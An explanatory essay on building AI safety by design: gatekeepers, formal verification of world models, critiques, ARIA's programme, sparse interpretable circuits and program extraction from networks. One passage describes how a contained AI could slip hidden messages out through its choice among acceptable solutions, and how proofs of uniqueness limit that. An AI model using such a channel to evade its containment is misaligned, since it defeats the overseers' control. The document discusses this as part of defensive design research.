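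An AI agent that searches for constructions by trying thousands of recipes and keeping the best is an optimiser, as training is. If the best recipe is a long list of unexplained steps, people may learn no more from it than from trained weights.

A formula can be just as unhelpful. One reader of the challenge found a closed-form solution for a related type of layer but described it as essentially gradient descent, because each new fact requires updating everything stored so far.

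It matters whether people can follow the recipe and use it to predict what happens when the task changes. I don't think it matters much whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The right test also depends on what people want to do with their understanding. The reader who found the closed-form solution suggested three goals: adding facts to a network, removing them cleanly, and finding them in a layer that also does other work. One of the designers wanted all three but cared most about finding facts. A recipe for efficient storage directly helps only with adding them. Another reader argued that finding structure in an existing network is easier than inventing it from scratch, so the challenge may be harder than it needs to be. ARC's mechanistic estimates avoid this difficulty because they start from the trained network's weights and don't require a hand-designed one.

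Researchers who build a copy can learn more by comparing its mistakes with the original's, because two networks with the same accuracy can fail on different inputs. Gibson's network passed this kind of check by producing false positives where a Bloom filter would.

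## What follows for building safe mechanisms by design?

Some researchers hope to make AI safe the way engineers make bridges safe. People would specify what a mechanism has to do, build it to that specification or check it afterward, and then rely on it because they know why it works. Even if hand-set weights do worse than trained ones on toy tasks, that doesn't rule out this approach, because the main proposals don't ask anyone to write a large network's weights by hand, and a mechanism can be provably safe without being efficient. A harder problem is that nobody can yet write down exactly what "safe" means for a general-purpose AI system.

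### A guarantee small enough to check by hand

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

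An invented heating system shows how the three fit together. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm (negative if it is too cold). The world model is

x after one hour = 0.8x + u

where u is the effect of the heating or cooling. The specification is that x must stay between −5 and 5. A trained network that nobody understands chooses u, and a short program called a *gatekeeper* checks each choice before it takes effect. If 0.8x + u is between −5 and 5, the gatekeeper lets the choice through. Otherwise it switches everything off, which makes u zero.

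If x is 4 and the network chooses u = 3, the room would reach 3.2 + 3 = 6.2. The gatekeeper blocks this choice, so the room goes to 3.2 instead. A choice that passes the check keeps the room within the limits by definition, and a blocked one leaves it at 0.8x, which is between −4 and 4. A room that starts within the limits therefore stays there, whatever the network chooses.

The proof depends on the 0.8 figure. Suppose someone insulates the room so that 90% of the difference remains after an hour. At x = 5 and u = 1, the gatekeeper predicts 5 and allows the choice, but the room reaches 5.5. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system for such errors and switching to a trustworthy backup. Here, turning everything off brings the room back to 4.95.

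The designers could also use a less exact world model, in which anything from 70% to 90% of the difference may remain. The gatekeeper would allow a choice only if the results at both extremes stay within the limits. This is a *sound overapproximation*, a model that includes everything that could happen along with some things that couldn't. It covers the room before and after the insulation, but the gatekeeper would also block some harmless choices.

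Even a small chance of error in the world model adds up over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and ε = 0.001, this bound is 97.6% for a day but only 0.016% for a year. Guaranteeing 99% for a year would require an ε of about one in 870,000. One remedy is to verify a system for a short period and move it to a safe state unless it passes verification again at the end of that period.

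### Replacing the network with verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had proposed, more ambitiously, that powerful hardware run only *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and they cite a checker only 300 lines long. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the code and the proof, as long as people control the specification and the checker.

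They expect that the most powerful systems in use "will generally not be neural networks", because networks are too messy to verify. Instead, a network would discover an algorithm through training, and AI would then rewrite it as ordinary code. They argue that networks are powerful because gradient descent can train them, which no longer matters once training is over, so verified code that replicates a network's function should perform just as well.

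Some of the small tasks support this. Polynomial methods approximated very smooth functions far more accurately than trained networks did. Ordinary software can also store random facts more compactly than a network. Networks trained on a random table of zeros and ones stored about 2 bits per weight. A computer usually uses at least 16 bits to store each weight, so a plain copy of the table takes at most an eighth of the memory.

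But people already know how to write the program for these tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that trained translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code, so the claim of equal performance depends on someone first extracting the algorithm from the network.

They also argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it. This is true within a formal model, but the only proof of a true property may be far too long to find. A program with two 64-bit inputs, for example, has about 3 × 10³⁸ cases to check one by one. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

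Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the AI itself to be ordinary code, or even interpretable. If the verifier can establish that the AI's outputs are acceptable, it doesn't matter how the AI was made.

### What the critics dispute

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbol systems, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it could not guarantee a safe landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to such missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so by that estimate perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

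Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that every guarantee is about a model. She replies that a model can be accurate without being exact, as in the heating example, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world. In a formal model, these assumptions are at least explicit, which makes wrong ones easier to find but doesn't correct them.

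The disagreement is clearest over machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson points out that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

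Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that the proposal was for a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. Checking a sequence against a list is an exactly specified task, and a proof could cover it. The experts who draw up the list would still have to answer the biological question, so the proof would guarantee that the machine follows their judgement but not that their judgement is right.

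A third dispute concerns scope. Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She considers it better suited to well-understood fields, such as electricity grids and supply chains. In another comment, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates limit themselves to closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI when they argue that it is important.

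Ammann proposes containing an advanced AI and extracting only solutions to formal problems. Even a correct solution could carry a hidden message. If 1,024 solutions are acceptable, the AI's choice among them can convey 10 bits. Ammann therefore suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only acceptable one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. This works for some mathematical problems, but most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so she also allows a looser limit on the hidden information.

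### Where the work stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), which sets out the programme's revised plan, says the original aim was to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

AI then progressed faster than the programme expected. The programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a shift in its applications towards cybersecurity. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

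Most of the planned guarantees concern things that AI produces, such as code, chip designs and control systems. The programme also hopes to use *certificates* to verify some systems that contain neural networks. One kind of certificate is a quantity proven only to decrease, like the size of x in the heating example when everything is off. A trained network can search for such a quantity in a complicated system, and a much simpler program can then check it.

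### Do the small-network gaps count against the hope?

One could argue that if people can't match training on a task as simple as storing random facts, they have little chance of designing a competitive mechanism for anything harder. Developers would then use the trained network instead of the safer design. Hatfield-Dodds similarly predicts that explicit programs won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best.

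How serious this is depends on whether the gap grows. Suppose a trained network stores 2 × width² facts. A construction with a tenth of the prefactor always needs ten times as many weights to store the same number. A construction that stores 2 × width^1.5 facts has to be width^(4/3) neurons wide to keep up. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, so it needs width^(2/3) times as many:

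| Width of the trained network | Weights needed with a tenth of the prefactor | Weights needed with an exponent of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10× | 22× |
| 10,000 | 10× | 464× |
| 1,000,000 | 10× | 10,000× |

A developer can pay for a constant gap with a larger network. A growing gap soon costs too much.

In the memorisation results, the July 2026 recipe fell behind trained networks by a roughly constant factor at 90% accuracy and by a growing one at 100%. The gap at 100% matters more for safety, since a guarantee usually has to cover every case. But Garcia and colleagues' construction stores every fact with the best possible growth rate, so the growing gap came from one recipe and can be avoided with hand-set weights.

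Needing ten times as many weights could still rule out a design for a whole AI system, but it hardly matters for a small component. If a safety-critical part makes up 0.1% of a network's weights, making it ten times larger increases the total by only 0.9%.

Some of the other work that safety requires also decreases over time. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers could reuse specifications and verification methods from one AI system to the next, whereas they have to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new one. The extra computation an inefficient network needs doesn't decrease in this way, because it recurs every time the network runs.

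The safe mechanism doesn't have to do the main job, though the argument from gaps also assumes that it does. The gatekeeper in the heating example is no good at heating a room, and its backup just switches everything off. Ammann describes a more general version, the *black-box simplex architecture*, in which an advanced controller runs the system as long as a simpler, verified one could still bring it back to safety. The advanced controller can be a trained network, even if its efficiency is unexplained. The simple controller has to be reliable, but it can be slow or wasteful.

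Dalrymple and colleagues give another reason checking can be easier than matching performance. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing well, and a program that knows only the rules can reject every illegal move by a grandmaster. They add that it is still an empirical question whether this holds in other fields, where the world model may be the harder part.

A bigger difference between toy tasks and safety is that safety is harder to specify. When a network computes ANDs, everyone agrees on the right output for every input. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how one would specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would mean reliably reading its beliefs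 from its weights.

A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once an AI optimises for it. In small networks, training is sensitive to the choice of objective. In compressed computation, changing the exponent in the loss from 2 to 4 led to a completely different mechanism. Closing every performance gap between hand-built and trained networks would not solve the problem of specifying harm.

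The small-network results do count against the narrower hopes that people could soon write the weights of a capable AI system from theory, or guarantee a trained network's behavior by understanding its weights. The evidence against the second hope is that ARC still can't predict the accuracy of a 432-parameter network as well as random sampling can. Omohundro agrees that directly verifying the weights of large transformers is unlikely to be practical, so he favours gatekeepers. Researchers have tried several compromises between designing every weight and understanding none of them.

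### Training a network that people can read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

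They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

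A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. If each opening bracket counts as 1, a simple list with one bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list with two brackets in 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the circuit will probably misclassify it as a simple list.

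Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed that the complete model makes it on long lists. They also caused the model to make an error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. An engineer could use a readable circuit to find failures that ordinary tests might miss. But this circuit was flawed even though it was readable, and someone still had to find the flaw and would have to fix it.

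These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, both in training and in use. This overhead is much larger than that of the best fact-storing construction, which needs 6 to 10 times as many weights, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable AI. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time.

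Developers can avoid the extra compute of running a sparse model by keeping an ordinary model in use and training a sparse one as a readable companion to it. Gao and colleagues trained maps, called bridges, to translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, it became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Any conclusion about the ordinary model's safety depends on how faithfully the sparse model copies it.

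### Turning a trained network into a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested the step that Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on. Their method, MIPS, trains a small recurrent network on a task and automatically converts it into a Python program. It has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify the weights without changing what the network computes, and round those within 0.01 of a whole number.
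3. Group the network's hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with whole numbers or binary digits.
4. Search for the shortest formula that describes how the labels change.

For example, if a neuron takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the differences between them are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can replace them with the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. In a network that added binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output digit and a carry. This network carried in the usual way, unlike Primozic's.

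MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, so together they solved 43. The researchers included only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, so the success rate for tasks in general would be lower.

The method also quickly needs more computation as the number of digits grows, because MIPS tries every possible way to label clusters with binary digits. Two digits give four clusters and 24 possible assignments, three digits give 40,320 assignments, and four give about 21 trillion. A larger network would need a more efficient search.

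People can prove things about a program extracted from a network that testing can't establish. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes extracting a program for addition and proving in the verification language Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The program can then replace the network, but the proof doesn't show that the original network is right on every input.

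### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The two-neuron network for |x| is a small example of the same idea. The rule "if x is negative, return −x, otherwise return x" becomes one neuron for each case and an output that adds the two neurons' values.

Researchers know exactly what a network compiled from a program is meant to do, so they can use it to test whether a method for interpreting networks finds the right answer. Compiling is limited as a way of building capable AI because somebody must already have the program, and running the program directly is usually simpler and takes less compute than running it as a network.

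Compiled weights also need to be checked on a real computer, because a proof about exact real numbers may not apply to the rounded numbers that computers use. The 36-parameter adder, for example, needs 64-bit numbers. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about verifying networks in general.

Friedman and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid needing an existing program by training transformers to learn circuits that resemble one. The learned circuits have a readable structure, but as with weight sparsity, the network can use only mechanisms that fit the constraints.

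### Designing the structure and training the rest

Hybrid networks are another compromise. ALISTA shows that they don't have to lose performance, but its convergence proof requires suitable step sizes and thresholds, which training doesn't guarantee. A trained network can therefore work well without being covered by the proof.

Suppose the designers of the heating system remove the gatekeeper and set u = −kx, with training choosing k. Each hour then multiplies x by 0.8 − k, so the room approaches the right temperature whenever k is between −0.2 and 1.8. At k = 0.7, only 10% of the difference remains after an hour. If further training moves k to 1.9, the multiplier becomes −1.1 and the room swings between too warm and too cold by a growing amount. The designers therefore have to check that k is still between −0.2 and 1.8 after every round of training.

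A network may lose a guarantee with little change in its average performance. When Abudy and colleagues trained an exact counting network further without a penalty on weights, its weights moved away from their simple values, but its loss barely changed. A designer who looked only at the loss might conclude that nothing important had changed.

It is safer to choose a structure that guarantees the property for every value that training could produce. The gatekeeper does this, because its proof holds whatever the network's weights are. It sometimes blocks a good choice, but the designers can measure how often.

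### Proofs about ordinary software

Formal proofs have so far worked much better for ordinary code than for learned weights. Researchers have fully verified seL4, the core of a small operating system, but Ammann notes in a reply to critics that such work has taken a lot of human labour. Ammann expects AI to reduce that labour, and reports that the success rate of AI systems on miniF2F, a benchmark for proving theorems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year.

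If AI greatly reduces the expert labour needed for such proofs, the objection that formal verification takes too much labour will be much weaker. The need for proofs is also growing. Ammann writes in the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while people's ability to verify it hasn't kept pace. Secure software would make it harder for an attacker to steal an AI model or bypass a gatekeeper.

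Code is easier to verify than trained weights, partly because programmers divide it into functions with separate purposes. A proof can deal with each function in turn and then combine the results. The specification is also exact, since everyone agrees on what it means for a program to read outside its own memory. Weights usually have no such divisions, and the properties people care about most, such as honesty, have no agreed formal definition.

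Verifying the software that runs a neural network doesn't show that the network is safe. The program mostly multiplies inputs by weights, and a proof that it never crashes can hold for any weights of the right size, including those of a network that gives dangerous advice.
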